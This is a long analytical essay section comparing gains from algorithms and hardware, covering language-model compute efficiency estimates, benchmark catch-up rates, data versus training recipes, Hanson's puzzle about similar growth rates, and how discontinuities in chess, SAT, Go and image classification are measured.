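
### When hardware comes out ahead

Chips that double in speed every two years become 32 times faster in ten years. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved by only about 20-fold, which makes algorithms' share of the combined gain 46% on a log scale. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, using the 3,360-fold total for algorithms, their share is 70%.

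At a trillion operations a second, the smaller run would take less than three hours and the larger one about 400 years. A chip 32 times faster would shorten both by the same factor. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is modest in the smaller run and very large in the other. In chess, too, new engines saved the most computation when they had to play at a high level.

Even the low estimate of 485-fold is well above 32-fold, so the finding that algorithms contributed more than chips in large runs doesn't depend on the exact exponents. In small runs the two contributions are closer, and either could be larger. The figure for small runs is more trustworthy than the one for large runs because it rests on measurements near the scale in question.

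### Benchmarks, catching up and prices

Loss on old collections of text is a poor measure of recent models, which developers train to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers have therefore turned to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On most benchmarks, the best models get nearly everything right within a year or two.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, in the way that a chess rating can be worked out from games against different opponents. To find out what compute adds, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares one set of methods. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Among the most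 capable models, better methods added 0.297 points a year, so the annual saving in compute is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

The plausible range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold a year and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. When they followed the models that used compute most efficiently instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold. They assumed the compute saving is the same at every scale.

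A simpler approach is to record when a model first reached a given score and measure how quickly the compute needed to match it fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025. Across capability levels, the median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

One critic objected that these rates depended on a few inefficient models, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that their makers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median barely changed. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were responsible for the result.

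The critic's broader complaint, that the method is unreliable, is harder to answer. Rates for single levels of capability ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The Epoch AI article gives an extreme example of how this can happen. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that is a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. But the gap came from existing differences between the two companies' methods rather than from one month's research.

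A catch-up rate measures how soon other developers will have the resources to reproduce an existing ability, when they can learn from the first model or train on its output. Even a reliable rate wouldn't show how much better the leading developer could do with the same compute a year later, so it wouldn't answer the question Ho and colleagues asked. MIRI's overall guess for catching up is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

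Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models rather than training them. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best value. To remove the effect of falling profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3-fold a year.

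This remainder includes anything that makes a model cheaper to run at the same quality, such as better training data or a smaller network trained using a larger one. It also varies with the target score. For all models, before any adjustment, the price of reaching the highest scores on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

### How much does the leading developer owe to compute?

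Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally skilled. They compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, and estimated separate effects for training compute, release period and developer. Methods shared across the field reduced the training compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

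Differences between developers were larger than that, with some using compute up to 61 times more efficiently than the baseline group of small developers. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. With so much variation, a few unusual models can easily distort a trend line.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in their data was at first Llama 2 70B and later GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times more compute. On a logarithmic scale, the shared algorithmic gain of 7.5-fold is only 19% of the total. But Llama 2 70B poorly represents the frontier of 2023, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4. If compute had grown fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for leading models, it would have risen only 13-fold in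 the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and the algorithms' share would be 44%.

Their results below the frontier seem to contradict the finding that algorithms help large models most, but they measure catching up. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% (after adjusting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. These figures include savings from better data and from learning from larger models, both of which the LSTM experiments left out, and they track whichever model used the least compute.

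The annual rates are easier to compare side by side:

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss, for large models | Training compute | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | Training compute | 2.7-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | Running cost, after hardware | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Benchmark score | Training compute, by shared methods | 3.5-fold |
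| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | Training compute at the frontier | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Combined benchmark score | Least training compute of any model | 16- to 60-fold |

Several of these estimates are close to 3-fold a year, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three such figures together, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first comes from the loss of models trained over an 11-year period, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from 20 months of prices for running models. Training and running costs can change separately, so there is no strong reason to expect them to fall at the same rate.

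Some recent publications combine existing estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four, giving most weight to running costs, and gets 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses annual gains of 1.5-fold for compute per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending and at least 3-fold for algorithms. If the gain from algorithms is 3-fold, hardware accounts for 17% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%.

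### Better data, or better algorithms?

Ho now guesses that progress is about 10-fold a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. But he points out that at that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, and their designs don't seem different enough to explain such a gain. Better training data and scale-dependent improvement are possible explanations.

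Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on web text they had barely checked. They now filter it heavily, choose the data mixture carefully and add text written by other models.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models with different combinations of dataset and recipe, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't compare losses fairly between models trained on different text, so they tested the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

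At the largest scale, moving from the oldest text to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The researchers say data contributed 3.24 times as much as the recipe, which is the ratio of the two factors. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is 66%. Changing both together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This is far less than the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

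Chips that double in speed every two years would have become 8 times faster over the same period. Whether algorithms improved more than hardware depends on whether better data counts as an algorithmic gain. If it does, algorithms account for 57% of the combined improvement (log 15 / log 120). If the comparison leaves data out and counts only the recipes, they account for 39%.

These models were small, and the balance may be different in larger ones. The researchers suggest that mediocre text takes up capacity that a small network needs for better text, while a large network has room for both. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages many times. Gundlach and colleagues capped the gain from data at 3-fold, partly because a study using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP had found most older web collections within a factor of 3 of each other. Some of the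 newer recipes were designed to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

The choice of test matters as well. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. The researchers think much of the Pile's content was of little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test could have ranked the collections differently.

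Better data meets the definition of algorithmic progress, but it may not continue to improve in the same way as other kinds. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from one archive of the web, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve that archive. The experiment didn't test text written by models or experts, which developers now add to web data.

### Distillation and post-training

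In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if BERT's own training is left out. DistilBERT couldn't have been made without BERT, though, and training the two together took 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation saves training compute only for a company that can use a large model someone else has already trained.

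*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, while the catch-up estimate includes them. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the question is about the frontier or about how quickly abilities spread. Developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, so nobody can exclude every distilled model.

Post-training is everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. It produced the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The Epoch AI article cites an estimate that the first of these improved results on some mathematics and science benchmarks about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would. These models also use many more tokens per question, so part of that gain is a shift from training compute to running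 compute, like the one Jones measured in Hex.

Ho and colleagues excluded post-training, and the later benchmark studies account for it only partly, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Studies that leave out this compute will attribute the gains from a long, expensive post-training run to better algorithms.

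## Why do algorithm and hardware gains often look similar in size?

In most of the fields covered so far, algorithms account for roughly a third to two thirds of the combined gain. The economist Robin Hanson noticed this pattern in an early draft of Grace's survey. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), he wrote that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that algorithms seemed to improve at a rate "well within a factor of two" of hardware's. He found this odd because huge companies develop chips through closely coordinated research, while algorithms come from many small groups that copy one another and mostly concentrate on their own problems.

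Hanson preferred the explanation that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and faster machines let them test more of those ideas. He also considered three other causes that could link the two kinds of progress. Digital technologies might all improve quickly because engineers can reason about them formally, but many haven't improved nearly as fast. Better programming tools might speed up both kinds of research, or better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, but neither idea matched what he had heard about the two fields.

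Two growth rates can be "within a factor of two" of each other even when the total gains differ greatly. If hardware becomes 1,000 times faster, any algorithmic gain from 32-fold to a million-fold over the same period meets that standard. In one example Hanson quotes, hardware made solving sparse linear systems (large sets of equations in which most of the numbers are zero) 10,000 times faster over 25 years, while software made it a million times faster. The software gain is 100 times as large, but only 1.5 times as large on a logarithmic scale. Part of the similarity therefore comes from the way people compare the gains. The rest still needs explaining, because few technologies improve even half as fast as chips.

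### Which algorithms people measure

The similarity could be a result of selection, if people mostly measure algorithms that have visibly improved. Sherry and Thompson point out that the US presidential advisers who said algorithms had "vastly exceeded" processors relied on linear programming alone. To get a fairer sample, Sherry and Thompson took their problems from 57 textbooks, looking for one per decade since the 1960s in each of 11 areas of computer science. They found 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They then traced each family's improvements through more than 1,137 research papers.

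They counted only algorithms that always find the exact answer, and compared the number of steps each needs in the worst case:

speedup = steps with the old algorithm / steps with the new one

annual improvement = speedup^(1/years) − 1

The number of steps depends on the size of the problem, n, so the speedup does too. The maximum subarray problem, one of their algorithm families, shows how much this matters. The task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list. In the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, the answer is 4 and 2, which sum to 6. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed a simple method that adds up every possible run from scratch. There are roughly n² runs, and each takes up to n additions, so the work grows as n³. He soon reduced this to n². One way to do this is to extend each run one number at a time and keep a running total, so each new run takes only one addition.

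The last column of this table assumes that hardware becomes 1,000 times faster over the same period:

| Numbers in the list | Steps, n³ method | Steps, n² method | Speedup | Algorithm's share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 1,000-fold | 50% |
| 1 million | 10¹⁸ | 10¹² | 1 million-fold | 67% |
| 1 billion | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 1 billion-fold | 75% |

A machine that does a billion steps a second needs one second to run the n³ method on 1,000 numbers, but 32 years to run it on a million. The n² method takes 17 minutes on a million numbers. For the same discovery, a study of short lists would therefore find equal gains from algorithms and hardware, while a study of long lists would find a much larger gain from algorithms. By 1982 researchers had a method that needs only about n steps. No later method could do much better, since any method has to read the whole list.

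Across all the families, Sherry and Thompson compared the annual improvements with those of a standard test of processor speed:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

If hardware doubles in speed every two years, an algorithm family that improves at the median rate contributes 14%, 29% or 42% of the combined gain, depending on the problem size. The median family improves faster than hardware only when problems have about a trillion items.

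Few algorithm families improved at close to the median rate, however. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because researchers replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. If some common cause made algorithms improve at the same rate as hardware, most families should be near that rate, but many improved far more slowly or far faster.

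Selection is a good explanation for part of Hanson's pattern. People have little reason to write about algorithms that haven't improved, and they struggle to measure the ones that have improved enormously, because the old program never finishes. For example, the old MILP solvers failed on 149 of 240 test problems, so the average speedup excludes them. Comparisons of old and new programs therefore tend to overrepresent problems with moderate gains.

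But Sherry and Thompson's count leaves out much of the progress in the fields Hanson had in mind. They treat a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because large problems stay out of reach in the worst case. SAT solvers still take exponential time on some formulas, so decades of faster solving on real ones would not count as improvement. The count also excludes methods that save memory or divide the same work among several processors. Their finding that half of algorithms barely improved applies to worst cases and exact answers.

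*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 problems to examine what happens when the answer needn't be exact. One is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops once took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, with a route never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that take exponential time to solve exactly can be solved approximately in less than exponential time.

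Only about a fifth of the problems have benefited from approximation, and 85 to 90% show no noticeable speedup at any of the problem sizes or error levels that Li and colleagues tried. The speedups that do occur are usually either negligible or enormous. Approximation therefore widens the spread of results without moving more algorithms towards the hardware rate. Li and colleagues count only methods with a proven limit on their error, which excludes chess engines and neural networks.

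### Methods that pay only on fast machines

In a note he added to the post on 5 June, Hanson suggested that people might already know better algorithms that don't work well on small machines. For example, suppose one method needs n² steps and another needs 1,000 × n. With 100 items, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second 100,000. With a million items, the first takes 1,000 times as many steps as the second. Users will switch to the second method when their machines can handle more than 1,000 items, and anyone comparing programs before and after the switch will record algorithmic progress, even if both methods are decades old.

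*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this for AI:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability C equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the best available algorithm, so that a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, then C is 10,000. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises C to 40,000. The standard method of measuring algorithmic progress divides C by T, which gives 100 before compute doubles and 200 after, so algorithms appear to have improved exactly as much as compute. As long as A is larger than T, this method attributes equal gains to algorithms and compute, even if nobody has discovered a better algorithm. Nobody has fitted the formula to data, but it shows how an even split could arise purely from the way people measure progress.

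Experiments on language models support a milder version. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides improvements to language models into those that depend on large amounts of compute and those that don't. In its experiments, adding the compute-dependent improvements to a small model left performance the same or slightly worse. The compute-independent ones helped at every scale tested.

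Swap tests show that slow machines can't be the whole reason. On a computer from 1999, new SAT solvers solved an average of 41 more problems than old ones. On 1990s home computers, Stockfish 8 would have been about ten years ahead of its rivals. People at the time lacked these methods, even though their computers were fast enough to run them and benefit from them.

### Compute for finding and testing ideas

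Hanson favors the explanation that better hardware helps researchers find new methods. AlexNet's developers spent eight months trying out ideas, and Stockfish's developers test thousands of changes a year. Both groups would have run fewer experiments on slower computers.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each estimate is based on the experiments in the paper that introduced the innovation. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics processors, about 1/300 of the compute used to train a notable language model in 2023.

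A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a large cluster, used hardware nearly 600 times as powerful as the Transformer's.

Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.4. Compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must have spent more on experiments as well as using better chips. This doesn't prove that new ideas had become more expensive to find, because researchers with larger machines may have chosen to run larger experiments.

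To test how much a compute shortage would matter, Barnett counted the innovations that would have fitted under various limits. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have fitted on eight H100s, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But losing the other half could still be serious, depending on how valuable those innovations were, which he didn't measure. If the trends continue, the typical compute-using innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and limits that once seemed generous could become restrictive.

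Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which may use most of the research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. But researchers with less compute would probably choose their experiments more carefully.

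Whether they could make up for a shortage that way depends on how well researchers can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data on staff, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

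If research depends on the total amount of compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58. That makes them good substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips can make up for it by hiring. But researchers may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment now takes much more compute. In that case the elasticity is about zero, and extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run more experiments.

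With only 27 observations, Whitfill and Wu can't tell which version is right. They also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, whereas OpenAI's research compute is estimated at about nine times its training compute. A wrong ratio wouldn't by itself change the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years could.

Even if experiments do drive algorithmic progress, that wouldn't explain why the two gains are so similar. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

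growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The number λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Algorithms then improve in proportion to compute, but at the same rate only if λ/β happens to be close to 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that when growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research inputs, so a value near 1 describes the similar growth rates but doesn't explain them. The model is still useful because it predicts that a change in the growth of compute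 should lead to a change in the growth of algorithms.

### Shared budgets

Algorithms could also improve alongside compute because the same money pays for both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that AI companies' staff grew 2- to 3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that a single investment process drives growth in both staff and compute. A company with three times the budget can hire more researchers and buy more chips, so algorithms will improve alongside compute even if the researchers hardly use the new chips.

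Recent figures for language models fit this account. According to *From AGI to ASI*, compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4-fold. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, their growth rate is 2.7 times that of compute per dollar (ln 3 / ln 1.5), but only 0.8 times that of training compute (ln 3 / ln 4). With the higher estimate of 6-fold a year, the ratios are 4.4 and 1.3. The growth rates of algorithms and hardware are therefore within Hanson's factor of two only if "hardware" includes bigger budgets as well as better chips.

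Shared budgets don't explain well why algorithm and hardware gains were similar for chess engines and SAT solvers, because small groups and volunteers often wrote these programs on modest budgets while chipmakers spent heavily. Funding for algorithms and hardware might still have risen at similar rates, but Grace had too little data on research effort to check.

### What would happen if hardware progress slowed?

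The explanations make different predictions about a slowdown in hardware:

| Explanation | If hardware progress slows | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People measure algorithms that have improved | Algorithms continue at their own pace, and their share of gains rises | Algorithms chosen in advance don't tend to match hardware |
| Known methods become worthwhile on faster machines | Gains fade once people have adopted the methods that suit current machines | New methods bring little benefit on old machines |
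| Researchers need compute to find and test ideas | Discoveries slow down, perhaps after a delay | Teams with more compute but the same staff make more discoveries |
| The same budgets pay for both | Algorithms slow down only if research funding does | Progress follows spending, whether the money goes to staff or to chips |

From the mid-2000s, individual processor cores improved more slowly, while manufacturers put more cores on each chip. This provided a partial test of Hanson's prediction that progress would also slow for algorithms designed to run one step at a time, but not for parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many processors.

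Linear programming (LP) fits his prediction well. Between 1988 and 2004, LP algorithms became about 66% faster each year and machines about 59% faster. Over roughly the next two decades, both rates fell sharply but stayed close together, at 12% a year for algorithms and 16% for hardware, measured by running an old solver on new machines. Researchers then made new progress with methods that suit graphics processors, which are highly parallel. But this is only one field, and LP researchers may have run short of ideas for other reasons.

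Other evidence goes against Hanson. SAT solvers made one of their two largest jumps between 2016 and 2019, long after single-core speed gains had slowed. In Sherry and Thompson's data, researchers improved 34% of the known families during the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, although processors were still improving rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s. Li and colleagues report that progress in parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, when highly parallel machines were much rarer than they are now. Theorists can often find a better algorithm with pencil and paper, so their progress probably depends less on hardware. They can also reach a limit. Li and colleagues cite a study which found that about half of such problems already have algorithms that nobody can improve by this measure.

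If chips improved more slowly, AI compute wouldn't necessarily grow more slowly, because companies could buy more chips. If the growth of compute halved, Whitfill and colleagues' main model predicts that AI progress, measured by the length of the software tasks AI can complete, would halve too. The predicted fall is about 45% when they account for continued growth in staff. Much of this fall comes directly from smaller training runs. On their figures, algorithmic progress alone would slow by only about 30% if compute had been growing 4-fold a year before its growth halved. They tested one part of their model by comparing AI models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families, which shows the effect of training compute but not whether experiments need compute.

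Large-scale methods might also matter less if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies were increasing compute. Without that growth, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve models of a fixed size, and past experience may be a poor guide to how many they would find.

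AI companies could test some of this without waiting for a slowdown. The same paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute. It would be easier to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra compute helped and extra staff didn't, Hanson's preferred explanation would look much stronger. Companies' use of AI may provide another test. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI coding greatly speeds up the discovery of algorithms while compute for experiments grows at its usual rate, a shortage of experiments wasn't researchers' main constraint.

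## Was progress smooth?

Most of the yearly rates in the earlier sections are averages over several years or many problems, and an average can look steady even if progress came in bursts. "Smooth" could also mean that gains are about the same size every year, that they vary but none is very large, or that an old trend predicts later results well, which is what forecasters need.

A field can pass one of these tests and fail another. Grace found fairly consistent progress in factoring, where the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year. Extrapolating that rate from 232 digits at the end of 2009 gives about 287 ten years later, but the record in December 2019 was 240. The forecast failed because progress slowed, even though there was no jump.

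### The choice of scale

Progress that is slowing by one measure is always speeding up by some other measure, as Grace points out. Suppose a chess computer doubles in speed every two years, and each doubling adds 60 Elo points, the programmers' old rule of thumb:

| Years | Speed | Elo points gained | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 59% |
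| 10 | 32 | 300 | 85% |
| 18 | 512 | 540 | 96% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 600 | 97% |

In the last two years, the computer gains 512 times as much speed as in the first two, the same number of Elo points, and about a seventh as much in expected score. Its progress is therefore accelerating when measured by speed, steady when measured by Elo, and slowing when measured by expected score.

In 2012 a Google team reported 15.8% accuracy at sorting pictures into 20,000 categories, which it described as a 70% improvement over the best earlier result. The earlier accuracy must have been about 9.3%, so the error rate fell only from about 90.7% to 84.2%.

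Grace suggests that anyone asking whether self-improving AI would accelerate should probably measure its output on the same scale as its inputs. For example, if research effort is counted in doublings, performance should be too.

### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* makes jumps in different fields comparable by converting them into years of earlier progress:

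discontinuity = (progress since the last data point / earlier progress per year) − years since the last data point

In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. A burst of progress after a long stall doesn't count if it only brings the field back to its old trend.

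The result still depends on the assumed shape of the trend. When AI Impacts assumed that the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew linearly or exponentially, it found eleven moderate discontinuities in one measure of size and six in another. When it fitted a hyperbola, a curve that eventually climbs faster than any exponential, it found none. Its researchers therefore also judge whether each jump clearly departs from a well-established trend.

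AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in technology and society. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least 100 years. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts are more like an upper limit for technology in general.

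Computer chess had no such jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The most notable discontinuity, in 2008, was equivalent to about four years of progress at the previous rate.

Finding no discontinuity of ten years doesn't rule out jumps that users would consider enormous, because ten years is a high bar in a field that improves quickly. At 50 Elo points a year, a program would have to gain 550 points in one year to be ten years ahead, enough to score 96% against the previous champion. In integer programming (MILP), where Grace found that speed doubled every year, a solver would have to become about 2,000 times faster in a year.

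### Rybka 3 and the new computers of 2008

At 50 points a year, a four-year discontinuity between consecutive year-end lists means a rise of about 250 points, the usual 50 plus 200 for the four extra years. On the Swedish list, the testers began moving to faster computers at the same time as Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 as the leading program.

Two other rating lists, CCRL and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), also jumped at around the same time, although neither had changed its hardware. Grace found that the Swedish jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, which is also how much the average program on the Swedish list gained from the new computers. So both the engine and the hardware produced large jumps.

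Without the 120 points from the new computers, Rybka 3 accounts for about 130 points, or 2.6 years of progress at 50 points a year. That put it 1.6 years ahead of the trend. But the 50 points included gains from hardware. If software normally provided half of them, as Grace estimated, Rybka 3 brought about five years of software progress in one year, which put it about four years ahead of the software trend.

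Rating lists can also show jumps that do not reflect changes in the engines. In 2012 all the top engines on the CEGT list lost around 200 points at once, presumably because the testers changed their method. The 2008 jump is more believable because it appears on three lists.

Over longer periods, the chess trend predicted later ratings fairly well. In 1994, L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. At that rate they would have gained another 520 points by 2007, compared with 650 at 50 points a year, so the forecast would have been less than three years behind.

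### Jumps in the other fields

The same calculation works for speedups if it uses logarithms. In the SAT competitions that Grace studied, the average problem took 75% as long to solve in 2009 as in 2007, and 41% as long in 2011 as in 2009. The second fall is 3.1 times as large on a logarithmic scale (ln 0.41 / ln 0.75), so solvers made 6.2 years of progress at the 2007–2009 rate in two years, which put them 4.2 years ahead of that trend.

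This table applies the measure to the evidence from earlier sections. Except for chess and AlexNet, the estimates are rough calculations rather than AI Impacts' own results:

| Field | Earlier trend | Jump | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | Rybka 3 and new computers, 2008 | 4 |
| SAT | 13% less time each year | 2009 to 2011 | 4 |
| Go, 1990s | Just under one stone a year | Record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a year | 3 |
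| Go, 2016 | One stone a year | AlphaGo | 2 to 4 |
| Image classification | ImageNet results before 2012 | AlexNet | Less than 10 |
| Language models | 2.7-fold less compute each year | Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute | About 1 |

Some of these jumps are partly artefacts. The SAT trend is based on a single two-year interval, and the 2011 competition used newer processors and more of the slow problems on which performance tends to improve most. But performance improved faster in the second period on quick, medium and slow problems alike, so the mix of problems doesn't explain the whole change. The rules of the 1990s Go contest let the record move only in steps of two stones, which made progress look more uneven than it was. AlphaGo also had much more hardware than its rivals.

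AI Impacts measured AlexNet's improvement using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and on none of them found a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It had only two earlier years of results, though, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. AlexNet's result may have been a clear break from the slower progress before it, but there isn't enough earlier data to say how many years of progress it represented.

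Progress in SAT solvers shows the clearest pattern of bursts. Biere and colleagues found that on fixed hardware most years brought little improvement, with jumps every three to five years. When they grouped solvers by how similarly they performed, the main divisions coincided with the arrival of preprocessing and the new techniques of 2016. A ten-year average would include two or three such jumps and might change little from decade to decade, but it would be of little use for predicting the next year's progress.

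MILP is missing from the table because the available figures don't show a clear trend before each jump. Grace reports that some new versions of a solver brought more than five times as much progress as others. Progress on the production-planning model, an ordinary linear program, appears much smoother, but there are only three timings. Solving it became an average of about 2.0 times faster each year from 1988 to 1997 and 2.1 times faster each year from 1997 to 2003. The whole 477-fold gain of the first nine years could have come from a single version.

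One large change can also look like years of steady progress. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for most of the language-model gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and its benefit grew gradually as developers used more compute.

### What averages hide

Suppose a field has 100 standard problems, and each becomes 1,000 times faster to solve in a single year and stays the same in every other year. If ten different problems speed up each year, the average speedup (the geometric mean) is 1000^(10/100), or about 2-fold every year for ten years. The average improves smoothly even though each problem improves in a single jump.

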